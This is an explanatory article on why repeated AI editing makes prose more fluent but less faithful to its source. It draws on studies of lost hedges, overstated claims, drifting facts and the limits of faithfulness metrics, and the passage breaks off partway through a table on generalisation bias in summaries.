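# Why repeated AI editing can make a text seem better while its errors remain or grow

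## Fluency, fidelity and the parts of an editing loop

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write and rewrite prose. People use these models both to draft text and to edit it, for example to shorten a report, clean up a paragraph or make a translation sound more natural. They often do this in an editing loop, in which a model produces a draft, a person or another model comments on it, a model revises it, and the cycle repeats with the new version.

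The prose usually gets smoother with each round of editing, but the text can also become less faithful to its source material. Someone who has only the latest version may have no way of noticing.

### Two properties of a text

Fluency is how well a text reads, meaning its grammar, flow, clarity and tone. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how well a text agrees with its source. The source is whatever the text must respect, such as an original draft, an article to summarise, a table of data or a set of instructions. Fidelity differs from truth. A report that copies a wrong reading from a laboratory notebook is faithful to the notebook but inaccurate.

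Judging fluency and judging fidelity take different evidence. In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) sort 111 criteria that researchers use to evaluate language systems, first by what the evaluator has to look at. An evaluator can rate fluency from a sample of the system's outputs, but also needs the inputs to rate how well a paraphrase preserves meaning. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, make the same distinction for translation, where fidelity is usually called adequacy. They treat fluency as mainly a property of the output and adequacy as a relation between the output and the source. A perfectly fluent sentence may omit something, reverse who did what to whom, change a name or add a claim that the source does not support, and a reader who sees only that sentence may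 have no way to tell.

Belz and colleagues also distinguish criteria based on countable errors, such as spelling, from criteria with no definable maximum, such as fluency. Even a text without a single awkward phrase might read better with a different word or sentence structure. An editor told to improve the flow in each round can therefore nearly always find something to change, long after the real faults of style are gone.

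Wording and meaning are also harder to separate than the definitions imply. Belz and colleagues count the choice between near-synonyms as a matter of form, but add that evaluators need to know how close two synonyms must be to count as the same in meaning. An editor may think that replacing "suggests" with "shows" is a stylistic edit, but in a scientific report it changes the claim.

### What each part of the loop has to work with

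An editing loop starts with a source and a draft, and whoever writes the draft normally has the source. A reviewer then rates the draft or lists its faults. The reviewer may be a person or a model, and a model in this role is called a judge. A blind reviewer sees only the draft, while an informed reviewer also sees the source. Both can object to a clumsy sentence or to two figures that contradict each other, but only the informed reviewer can check a figure against the source.

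Then a model or a person revises the current version, usually with the reviewer's comments and sometimes with the source. Finally, a rule determines whether the new version replaces the old one and whether to run another round. The rule may depend on a fixed number of rounds, a target score, or the approval of the person in charge. A rule that depends on a judge's score can use only the information the judge had. Researchers call the loop self-refinement when a single model writes, criticises and revises.

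Real editing loops often leave parts out. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine language models translate literary texts and then revise the translations for up to four rounds. In the simplest version, the model received the original and the translation and was asked for a better translation, with no separate review. A second version added a review, in which the model listed the translation's errors before revising. In a third, the model did not see the original and was told to improve the text without changing its meaning. The number of rounds was fixed, and each revision became the starting point for the next, whether or not it was an improvement.

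### A blood-pressure note and two rounds of polish

Suppose someone writes up a researcher's note on a small drug trial and gets one number wrong. A model then polishes the draft twice without seeing the note. Blood pressure is given in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

| Version | Text | Departures from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Source note | In a pilot with 40 patients, the drug may have lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg. Two patients dropped out. | – |
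| Draft | There was a pilot, it had 40 patients, and the drug may have lowered blood pressure by 14 mmHg. Also two patients dropped out of it. | 14 instead of 4 |
| After round 1 | In a pilot with 40 patients, the drug lowered blood pressure by 14 mmHg, although two patients dropped out. | 14 instead of 4; "may" gone |
| After round 2 | In a 40-patient pilot, the drug lowered blood pressure by 14 mmHg. | 14 instead of 4; "may" gone; dropouts gone |

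The last of the three write-ups is the best written and the least faithful. The figure of 14 is a preserved error, a mistake already in the draft that survives revision. The other two departures are introduced errors, which the revisions added. One is the omission of the two patients who dropped out. The other is a change in the strength of a claim, because round 1 removed the note's caveat that the drug might have done nothing.

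Comparing the draft with the first revision reveals errors the edit introduced, such as the missing "may", but not errors it preserved. The number 14 appears in both versions, so a reader can catch it only by checking the source or by knowing that 14 mmHg would be a surprisingly large effect. The introduced error also makes the preserved one worse, because removing "may" from "may have lowered by 14" presents the wrong number as a finding.

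Drift is the total change in meaning between the source and the current version. It has to be measured against the source because each round here made only one small change to the previous version, and an editor who reviewed each round separately would have approved them all. Counting departures from the source is a crude measure of drift because it gives a lost detail the same weight as a tripled effect.

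A summary is meant to leave things out, so an omission is not always an error. Whether the write-up can omit the dropouts depends on its purpose. But in a trial of 40 people, two dropouts are one patient in twenty, and if they left because the drug made them ill, omitting them makes the result look better than it should. The lost "may" matters because a faithful text has to keep what its source leaves open as well as what it states. Gain and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which does not make clear whose proposal it was. If the target language allows the same ambiguity, a translation that specifies whose proposal it was adds information.

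Edits like these can easily pass for polish, and records of human revision suggest why. Liu and Litman (2026), in *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation*, use a collection of 4,018 sentence-level revisions from Wikipedia, research preprints and news articles, each labelled by intention. About three quarters are labelled clarity, fluency, coherence or style, and 896 are labelled as changes of meaning. Only 11 of the 615 deletions are labelled as changes of meaning. Human editors may delete with great care, but the labels describe an edit's purpose rather than its effect, so a cut made for clarity is labelled clarity even if it removed a fact. The deletion in round 2 would very likely be labelled the same way.

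### Two scores for one translation

Translation researchers began to score the two properties separately long before language models existed. John B. Carroll ran an early trial, published as *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) by ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government on machine translation. He reasoned that a translation's two main characteristics, intelligibility and fidelity to the sense of the original, are conceptually independent. He had 36 readers rate sentences from six English versions of a Russian book, three by human translators and three by machines. The readers rated each sentence's intelligibility without reference to the original. To rate fidelity, they read the translation first, then the original, and rated how much the original told them that they had not already understood. A higher rating meant a less faithful translation. Half the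 readers knew no Russian and used a careful English translation in place of the original.

The two sets of ratings were almost mirror images and gave different information for only a few sentences. This is evidence against needing two scores, at least in 1966. Machine translations then averaged between 4.7 and 5.7 on a nine-point scale of intelligibility, where 5 means that the reader gets the general idea only after considerable study. When translations this poor got the grammar wrong, they were likely to get the meaning wrong too.

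The separation became routine in the 1990s, in evaluations for ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, report that panels judged the fidelity of translations in 1992, and that the 1993 suite measured adequacy and fluency. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, explain that the panels consisted of professional translators, who were hard to engage for a week or more and harder to bring to a consensus. Two simpler tasks for ordinary English speakers replaced the panels. For fluency, evaluators judged whether each sentence read like good English, without seeing a reference translation. For adequacy, they saw a professional translation divided into fragments, mostly shorter than a sentence, and judged how much of each fragment's information the machine translation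 contained. Each judgment *j* on the five-point scale was converted to (*j* − 1)/4, a number between 0 and 1, and a passage's score was the average over its sentences for fluency or its fragments for adequacy.

Fluency and adequacy scores still tended to agree. In the January 1994 round, one French-to-English system ranked first on both scores, as did one Spanish-to-English system. But the French-to-English system with the lowest fluency was not the one with the lowest adequacy. Evaluators continued to score the two qualities separately. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) reproduces a form on which they rate each sentence from 1 to 5 for adequacy and from 1 to 5 for fluency.

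Current systems, unlike earlier ones, rarely produce broken sentences, and Gain and colleagues point out that this fluency can conceal adequacy errors that can be seen only by comparing the output with the source. Carroll's two characteristics were independent in principle but nearly redundant in his data. Now that systems are fluent, the distinction between them has begun to matter in practice.

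### What "quality" refers to

Measurements from the translation loops of Tan and colleagues show that fluency and fidelity do not always change together. Professional evaluators assessed the output of four models before and after revision. They rated their overall impression from 0 to 100 and marked individual errors, from which the researchers calculated separate scores for fluency and for accuracy, their term for fidelity. The changes below are for the simplest loop, in which the model had the original throughout.

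| Model | Overall impression | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.7 | +4.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.3 | +2.2 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +3.1 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.0 | +0.7 | −1.2 |

All four models improved in overall impression and fluency, but three lost accuracy. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, started with by far the least accurate translations, so it had the most to repair. The losses are small, and a direct comparison gives reason not to read much into them. Professional translators who compared DeepSeek-V3's first and final versions side by side preferred the final one for accuracy in 50% of passages and the first in 16%, with the rest tied. The comparison covered only German and Spanish, and nearly all of the advantage came from Spanish. In German, they preferred the final version in 14 of the 27 passages that were not ties. So when a model can see the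 source, revision seems to raise fluency fairly reliably and to change accuracy slightly in either direction. The contrast is sharper without the source. When DeepSeek-V3 revised without it, an automatic judge scored its fluency 2.0 points higher and its accuracy 3.8 points lower, although its instructions were to leave the meaning alone.

A study that reported only the overall impression would have recorded four improvements in "quality". Many studies report something similar. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers in which people rated computer-generated text. The papers used "quality" to mean five different things and "fluency" to mean fifteen. One meaning of "quality" combined grammar, fluency and correctness relative to the input in a single rating. Just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria. Automatic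 scoring has a similar problem. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that researchers commonly use general-purpose metrics to represent overall quality. In a sample of 50 papers checked by hand, only 6% stated what each of their metrics was supposed to measure.

Raters may judge only the output even when they can see the source. In a 2018 evaluation by Novikova and colleagues, people rated sentences that a system had generated from data, with the data on the same screen. They were asked whether a native speaker could have produced each sentence. Belz and colleagues classify this as a judgment of the output alone because the data isn't mentioned in the question, though they allow that seeing the data may have influenced some of the ratings.

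## What a single AI rewrite does to meaning

When a language model edits a paragraph, it usually writes the whole paragraph again. It generates the text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece based on the instructions, the original and what it has written so far. A sentence stays the same only if the model reproduces it exactly, so a request to fix one clumsy sentence can also change sentences that needed no work.

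With a patch, by contrast, the model specifies which words or lines to replace and supplies new ones, and ordinary software makes the substitution. The rest of the text stays the same, so a reviewer knows where to look for new errors.

### Rewriting more than the task requires

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) illustrates the difference between patching a text and rewriting it. Its example is a short scientific manuscript that describes a neural network component with 12 layers and later cites a reference that does not exist. A patch replaces only the line with the false reference. A rewrite of the whole block also fixes the reference but changes 12 layers to 16, and both versions look finished. Yang scripted that change to test an editing tool, so the example shows that regeneration can introduce such an error, not how often it does. Patches can also go wrong. When a model wrote its own patches,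 one replaced the false reference with a real one that belonged to a different claim.

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) observe in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* that models often make scattered edits that depend on one another, while people tend to put dependent changes into one self-contained edit. Suppose a model changes "the results" to "the result" at the start of a sentence and "were" to "was" near its end. Rejecting only one of these changes makes the sentence ungrammatical. When a paragraph has many such linked changes, accepting the whole rewrite becomes easier than sorting through it.

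Researchers can count needless edits in grammar correction because annotators have already marked the errors in standard test sets. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, mostly on essays by learners of English. The simplest prompt asked for grammar and spelling corrections and told the model to copy any sentence without errors. Precision, the share of a model's edits that match the annotators' corrections, was often below 45%. Some of the unmatched edits were probably harmless synonyms or valid alternative corrections, so low precision is evidence of excess editing and only indirectly of lost meaning.

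Telling the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase raised precision, but the share of real errors they corrected fell by 6 to 22 percentage points. Gemini 3.1-Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 at once, but models also missed more errors in larger batches. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) links overcorrection to the goal of pre-training, which is to predict text. If that is right, a model may replace a correct but slightly unusual phrase simply because a smoother one is more probable.

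AI models also make needless changes to code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 changed more code than the repair required. Telling the models to preserve the existing code cut the average excess by about a third and slightly increased the share of repairs that worked, so restraint involved no trade-off, unlike in grammar correction. Unlike an essay, code also comes with tests that can reveal when a needless change has broken something.

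### Eighty-six essays, revised by students and by models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models revise the same prose. The researchers used existing essays for or against self-driving cars, which 86 university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student wrote a first draft, received an expert's comments on matters from word choice to evidence and reasoning, and then revised the draft. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three models, gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-3.5-haiku, with five instructions.

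| Type of revision | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Develop the draft's ideas in more detail and depth |

They measured the changes in two main ways. The first used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from a text. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so the distance between the embeddings of a draft and its revision roughly measures how much the content changed. The direction in which the embeddings move also shows whether different essays are becoming more alike.

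The second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often each word occurs. If P(w) and Q(w) are the frequencies of a word w in the draft and the revision, and M(w) is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log[Q(w)/M(w)].

The sums run over all words. The result is zero when both texts use each word equally often, and largest when they share no words.

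The models changed the essays more than the students did by both measures. The students' revisions moved a short way through the embedding space in varied directions, while the models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that no student essay occupied. Word divergence centred on 0.2 to 0.3 for the students. It averaged 0.476 under the general instruction for claude-3.5-haiku, the model that shifted the essays least, and exceeded 0.7 in many of gpt-5-mini's revisions. The models also cut pronouns by roughly 40 to 60%, which removed much of the first-person voice.

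Completion and expansion produced the largest shifts, as one would expect from instructions to add material. More surprisingly, Abdulhai and colleagues also found shifts under the grammar and minimal instructions. But the minimal instruction was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is not what most people mean by a minimal edit. Average word divergence under it was between 0.57 and 0.62 for the three models, more than claude-3.5-haiku produced when told simply to revise. The minimal-instruction results are therefore good evidence about rewriting at constant length, but weak evidence about what happens when someone asks for as few changes as possible.

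The grammar result depends heavily on the expert's comments. Measured with one embedding model, gpt-5-mini's grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them. For gemini-2.5-flash, the figures were 0.033 and 0.012. So about two thirds of the shift seems to come from giving a model criticisms of an essay's content while asking it to correct only the grammar. This is a realistic mistake, since people often paste a reviewer's full comments into a prompt. A plain request for grammar corrections appears to be considerably safer, though it can still damage a sentence.

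### A grammar edit that reversed an argument

One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When claude-3.5-haiku edited the passage for grammar, it changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready.

The student argued that the country should wait because the benefits were no greater than the drawbacks. In the edited version, the drawbacks are no greater than the benefits, which is a reason to go ahead, but the conclusion is still that the country should wait. The model replaced "perks" with "benefits" and "cons" with "drawbacks", which are reasonable, more formal synonyms, but swapped their positions. The original clause had no grammatical error.

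The edit also removed "perhaps" and added that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages. These changes turned a tentative doubt about the technology into an objection to its timing. A reader skimming the new sentence would probably notice only that it sounds more polished.

A general revision by gpt-5-mini changed another essay less drastically. The student had listed specific objections to self-driving cars, including a learning curve, lost profits in other parts of the economy and situations in which the car could not make a decision. The revision kept the essay's position and most of the benefits, but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed the essays' conclusions, usually in favour of self-driving cars. They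 support this with examples like these rather than a count of essays that changed sides, so it is hard to know how common full reversals are.

### What embedding distance can and cannot show

Both measures can miss the reversed sentence. "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and "the cons do not outweigh the perks" contain the same words, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is zero. Embeddings take word order into account, but a whole essay's embedding also reflects its topic, vocabulary and style, so reversing one sentence in thirty may barely change it.

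Conversely, turning a chatty first-person essay into formal prose can move its embedding a long way even if every claim stays the same. Distance alone cannot show how much of the shift is a change of meaning and how much is a change of voice. The distances do show that models revise differently from students, and that the models' revisions make essays more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues found the same pattern with a second embedding model.

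Similarity is therefore a sensible minimum requirement. Ziegenbein and colleagues use it this way when they train a model to suggest edits. They set the threshold low enough that about 99% of human edits in a reference collection would pass, and they test separately for fluency and for whether an edit resembles human edits. A suggestion below the threshold is suspect, but one that passes may still have reversed a claim.

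### The writing trial and its neutral essays

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and gave the other 55 access to gpt-4o-mini, to use as they liked. In the group with access, 28 people used it lightly or not at all to produce text, and 27 relied on it heavily. Another model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

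The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but both groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

The trial assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong view about money and happiness might well have let the model write more, and would have written a neutral essay anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, although it would dilute any effect of heavy use. The trial also studied writing with a model from the start, so there was no finished human draft whose meaning an edit could have changed. Its result fits the idea that models push prose towards the middle, but the essay revisions are better evidence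 about editing.

### Rewritten claims and what counts as the same meaning

People can judge meaning more directly when the text is a single claim. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite claims from scientific papers for purposes such as better grammar, better flow, a more cautious tone or a stronger impression on reviewers. Each of these prompts ended with an instruction not to alter the facts. In two other conditions, the model inserted a single word, either a hedge such as "roughly" or a decorative word such as "noteworthy".

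Four researchers then checked 282 of the rewritten claims and found the meaning preserved in 81.8% of their judgments. The figure ranged from 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers to 90.0% for decorative words. Where two annotators judged the same claim, they agreed 79% of the time. But most judgments were "preserved", so they would often have agreed by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.25, while a measure less sensitive to lopsided answers gave 0.71. The annotators agreed that changes were uncommon, but not on which claims had changed. One found a changed meaning in fewer than 5% of claims and another in almost a third.

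These results are more reassuring than the student essays, but several details limit the reassurance:

- The annotators did not assess the grammar and fluency rewrites, the most ordinary kinds of polishing. There is indirect evidence that these are fairly safe, because they had little effect on how 11 other models judged the claims against a table or figure.
- For the cautious rewrites, the annotators saw only cases that had passed a filter for hedges inserted just before numbers or comparisons. The filter removed 26% of the rewrites in that condition. If all of those had changed the meaning, the share preserved would fall from 78% to about 58%.
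- A low rate per claim can still be a high rate per page. If each claim had an independent 18% chance of changing, a passage of ten claims would have an 86% chance of containing at least one change.

The annotation rules matter even more than the sampling. Under these rules, changing "20% better" to "approximately 20% better" counted as a change of meaning, because a result of 21% might support the second claim but not the first. Changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" counted only as a change of tone, though the two phrases mean different things to a scientist deciding how far to trust a method. A rewrite could therefore pass this test and still change how strongly the evidence seems to support a claim.

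### Lost hedges and strengthened claims

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured that kind of change. They had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. A separate model compared each original with its paraphrase, without being told which was which, and judged whether one expressed more certainty. It made each comparison twice, once in each order, in case the order affected its judgment.

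Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings differed from the original in certainty, as did 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most of the models raised certainty about one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. But gpt-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the scientific findings, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it in the radiology sentences.

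In one case, a radiologist wrote that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a possible explanation for a finding on a chest image. The paraphrase presented the disease as the definite cause. The blood-pressure note lost its uncertainty in the same way when "may" was dropped, but here the change could lead a doctor to begin treatment before considering the alternatives.

Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of tentative and confident original sentences, because a tentative sentence has more room to become more certain than less. When paraphrasing scientific findings or rewriting them as news, four of the five models strengthened 50 to 75% of the tentative sentences but weakened only 20 to 50% of the confident ones. Shorter outputs did not fully explain the difference. Neither did randomness in how the models choose words, since distortion increased when the researchers removed that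 randomness.

It is less clear why models strengthen claims when they rewrite. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between whether a model already treats a claim as true and whether it strengthens that claim. Models may have learned to imitate genres such as science journalism, where hedges are rarer, or training on human preferences may have rewarded decisive answers. The rewriting experiment doesn't directly support either explanation. AI summaries have a related tendency to overgeneralise.

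Larger models don't consistently preserve certainty better than smaller ones. On the radiology sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 27.4% of paraphrases, against 29.1% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed it in 19.0%, fewer than gpt-5.4-nano but more than the mid-sized gpt-5.4-mini, at 11.1%. Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty reduced the average rate for scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. It also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, so the bias towards certainty nearly disappeared, but most of the individual errors remained.

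These percentages include slight changes, and people find certainty hard to judge. Agreement between human annotators was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The judging model matched the annotators' average view better than a typical individual annotator did, which makes the overall pattern more trustworthy than any single verdict. The results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues because a paraphrase can report the same finding, and so preserve the meaning by one standard, while presenting it as better established than the source did.

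Polishing can also turn a claim into a stronger one. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the original text described a model as having "excelled in Writing". After a rewrite intended to impress reviewers, the figure "compellingly demonstrates" that the model reaches peak performance on writing tasks. Peak performance suggests that nothing did better, which is more than the original claimed. One of the models used to check claims against the evidence rated the original as supported in nine of ten attempts and the rewrite in none.

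Doctors tend to add hedges when they revise AI-drafted notes. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares AI drafts with the versions clinicians approved. Where clinicians replaced text, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. This suggests that the drafts were often more definite than the clinicians wanted, although longer replacements would also contain more hedges. The AI was drafting these notes, not rewriting human ones, so they show a problem with AI-written prose more generally.

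### Altered numbers, citations and added content

There is less evidence on whether polishing alters facts. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example in which a model asked only to polish a peer review added new information, though the prompt did not explicitly ask it to preserve the content. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that AI-written peer reviews give papers higher scores, but that finding does not cover reviews a model only polished.

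*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) lists numerical drift between tables and prose among the risks of AI-assisted medical writing. The paper tested its checking software on planted errors, so the results do not show how often models introduce such errors. For citations, *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports an investigation of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, which found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them. It also describes more than 100 hallucinated citations in published papers from another conference, NeurIPS. These errors got past authors and sometimes reviewers, but the counts do not show whether they entered during drafting, literature search or editing.

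## What summarisation research shows about fluent but unfaithful text

Errors are easier to study in summaries than in finished manuscripts. A summary is short enough to check claim by claim against a fixed source. An invented citation in a manuscript could have come from the first draft, a literature search or a late round of polishing, and often nobody has kept the versions that would show which. Researchers call content that the source does not support "hallucination". *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) gives a similar reason for testing hallucination detectors on summaries: the evidence is in the text, so checking takes little interpretation.

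### Contradictions and additions

An unfaithful sentence can contradict its source or add something the source doesn't mention. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give an example that does both in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. One model's summary described a bid by "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" to "become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election". The summary names the wrong party, which contradicts the article, and adds the year, which is correct but not in the article.

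Additions are harder to check than contradictions. A checker can point to the passage that a summary contradicts, but to confirm an addition, they have to read the whole source and find no support for it. Maynez and colleagues would accept additions that are true, and a newspaper reader may well welcome an added detail such as the year. But a scientist whose paper gains a fact in editing has to find a reference for it, even if it is true.

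Trained annotators checked summaries that four systems and the BBC's journalists had written for 500 BBC articles. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained words that all three annotators marked as hallucinated. Added information was far more common than misuse of the article's own material, a category slightly broader than contradiction. Only 27% of the best system's summaries were faithful to the article, and another 8% were unfaithful but true.

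The journalists' summaries, which had a rate of 77%, were the opening sentences of the articles and often contained facts that the remaining text did not repeat. Systems trained on such pairs learned from thousands of examples to add information. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence about summarisation in general, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites another analysis of three systems that put the rate at 25%. Misuse of the article's own material is better evidence against the models because it occurred in 17 to 20% of their summaries, compared with 7% of the journalists'.

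ROUGE, the standard automatic score, hardly reflected any of this. It measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. The "Goldwin" sentence scored 42.4 out of 100 on single-word overlap, above the best system's average of 38.4, because it had the right topic and most of the right vocabulary. Across all the summaries, the rank correlation between ROUGE and the annotators' faithfulness judgments was between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

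### How entailment and question-answering checks work

Two kinds of check compare the summary with the source instead. The first uses entailment: one text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Researchers train a classifier on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither, then give it the source and the summary. Long sources need extra steps, which Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, set out as follows:

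1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. For each summary sentence *s*, find the *K* source sentences with the most similar embeddings, and take each with its neighbours as a passage *d*.
3. Score *s* against each passage with a metric *M* and keep the highest score, max *M*(*s*, *d*).
4. Average these scores over all the sentences in the summary.

Keeping the highest score makes sense because one passage is enough to support a sentence. But it also means that a contradicting passage has no effect if another passage seems to support the sentence. Averaging hides errors too, because if scores run from 0 to 1, one false sentence in a ten-sentence summary lowers the average by at most 0.1.

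In the second check, a model picks out a detail in the summary, such as a name, and writes a question which that detail answers. Another model answers the question from the source. If its answer matches the detail, the detail counts as supported. The summary's score is the share of questions with matching answers.

In the tests by Maynez and colleagues, entailment correlated at 0.43 with the faithfulness judgments, and question answering at only 0.04. One hallucinated summary stated that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer from the article was "coal", so the summary passed, even though the question tested only that correct detail. Questions based on a summary can also contain its false assumptions.

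Entailment was somewhat useful for picking faithful summaries. When Maynez and colleagues used it to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 27% for the best single system. They also warn that entailment is easy to game, because an article always entails a copy of its own first sentence.

### Where paraphrase defeats the checks

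A good faithfulness metric should give the same score to two summaries that mean the same thing. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of science fiction, legal judgments and computer science papers in ways meant to keep them equally faithful, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, compressing and replacing a statement with an equivalent negation. They then compared six metrics' scores before and after the rewriting.

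All six metrics changed their scores to some degree. UniEval, which uses questions to assess several qualities of a summary, failed on equivalent negations in all three collections. AlignScore, which is trained partly on entailment, gave much lower scores when legal summaries were paraphrased or compressed. MiniCheck's scores changed least, but it also had trouble with negations in legal text. The metrics were also less reliable for dense claims that resemble many parts of the source, the kind that condensing produces.

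Some of these drops in score may reflect real changes in meaning. Mujahid and colleagues used another entailment model to check that the rewrites were faithful, and a paraphrase can pass such a check while making a claim sound more certain. Still, it seems unlikely that changes in meaning explain all of the drops. An editing loop that accepted revisions based on such a score would tend to reject faithful rewording and favour sentences copied from the source.

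Simple metrics sometimes work better than sophisticated ones. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) found that word-overlap scores fell reliably as unrelated sentences were added to a summary. The metrics usually recommended as better at assessing content were the worst at detecting these additions.

### When people and models mark the errors

People also find it hard to detect unfaithful text. For the benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators gave each sentence a label such as "Contradicted" or "Not Mentioned". After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

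Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had much more trouble with crowd workers in *Real-World Summarization*. Their 124 workers checked "highlights", short promotional lines that a model had written from hotel descriptions. The workers marked errors in 42% of the highlights, but only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, one of which described a Dubai hotel as having views of the Hudson River. When in-house experts reviewed a sample of the marked errors, slightly more than half were not errors. Workers seem to have marked facts as unsupported when they could not quickly find them in a long description, so the true error rate is probably well below 42%.

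Of the three models given the same job, GPT-4o marked far too many errors, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini marked very few but was usually right about those. The mix of errors Gemma 3 marked was closest to the human mix, though it missed many claims that couldn't be checked against the description. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark more errors.

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that none of the models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, but this holds only for the longer descriptions. For the shorter ones, two sets of human markings had an overlap of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o's overlap with each set was 0.27 and 0.29. This match means little because the agreement between people was itself so low.

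On a separate set of 120 highlights, the overlap between a highlight's words and the hotel description had a surprisingly high correlation, 0.63, with the share of people who saw a hallucination. A recent entailment model reached 0.67, and an older one only 0.08. ROUGE worked poorly for Maynez and colleagues, but they used it to compare summaries with a reference summary, not with the source. Comparing a text's words with its source helps catch additions because it shows which words are new, but it would miss the error in the student essay where an edit swapped the benefits and drawbacks of self-driving cars.

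### Summaries that widen a scientific conclusion

A summary can keep a study's facts and still overstate its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They called a conclusion generalised if it dropped the limits on whom it applied to, put a past-tense result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

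One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking metformin or basal insulin. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim of safety that was not in the conclusion it was summarising.

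The table gives results for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which contained a generalised conclusion before they were summarised. The plain prompt asked for a summary, and the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalised conclusions, plain prompt | Generalised conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
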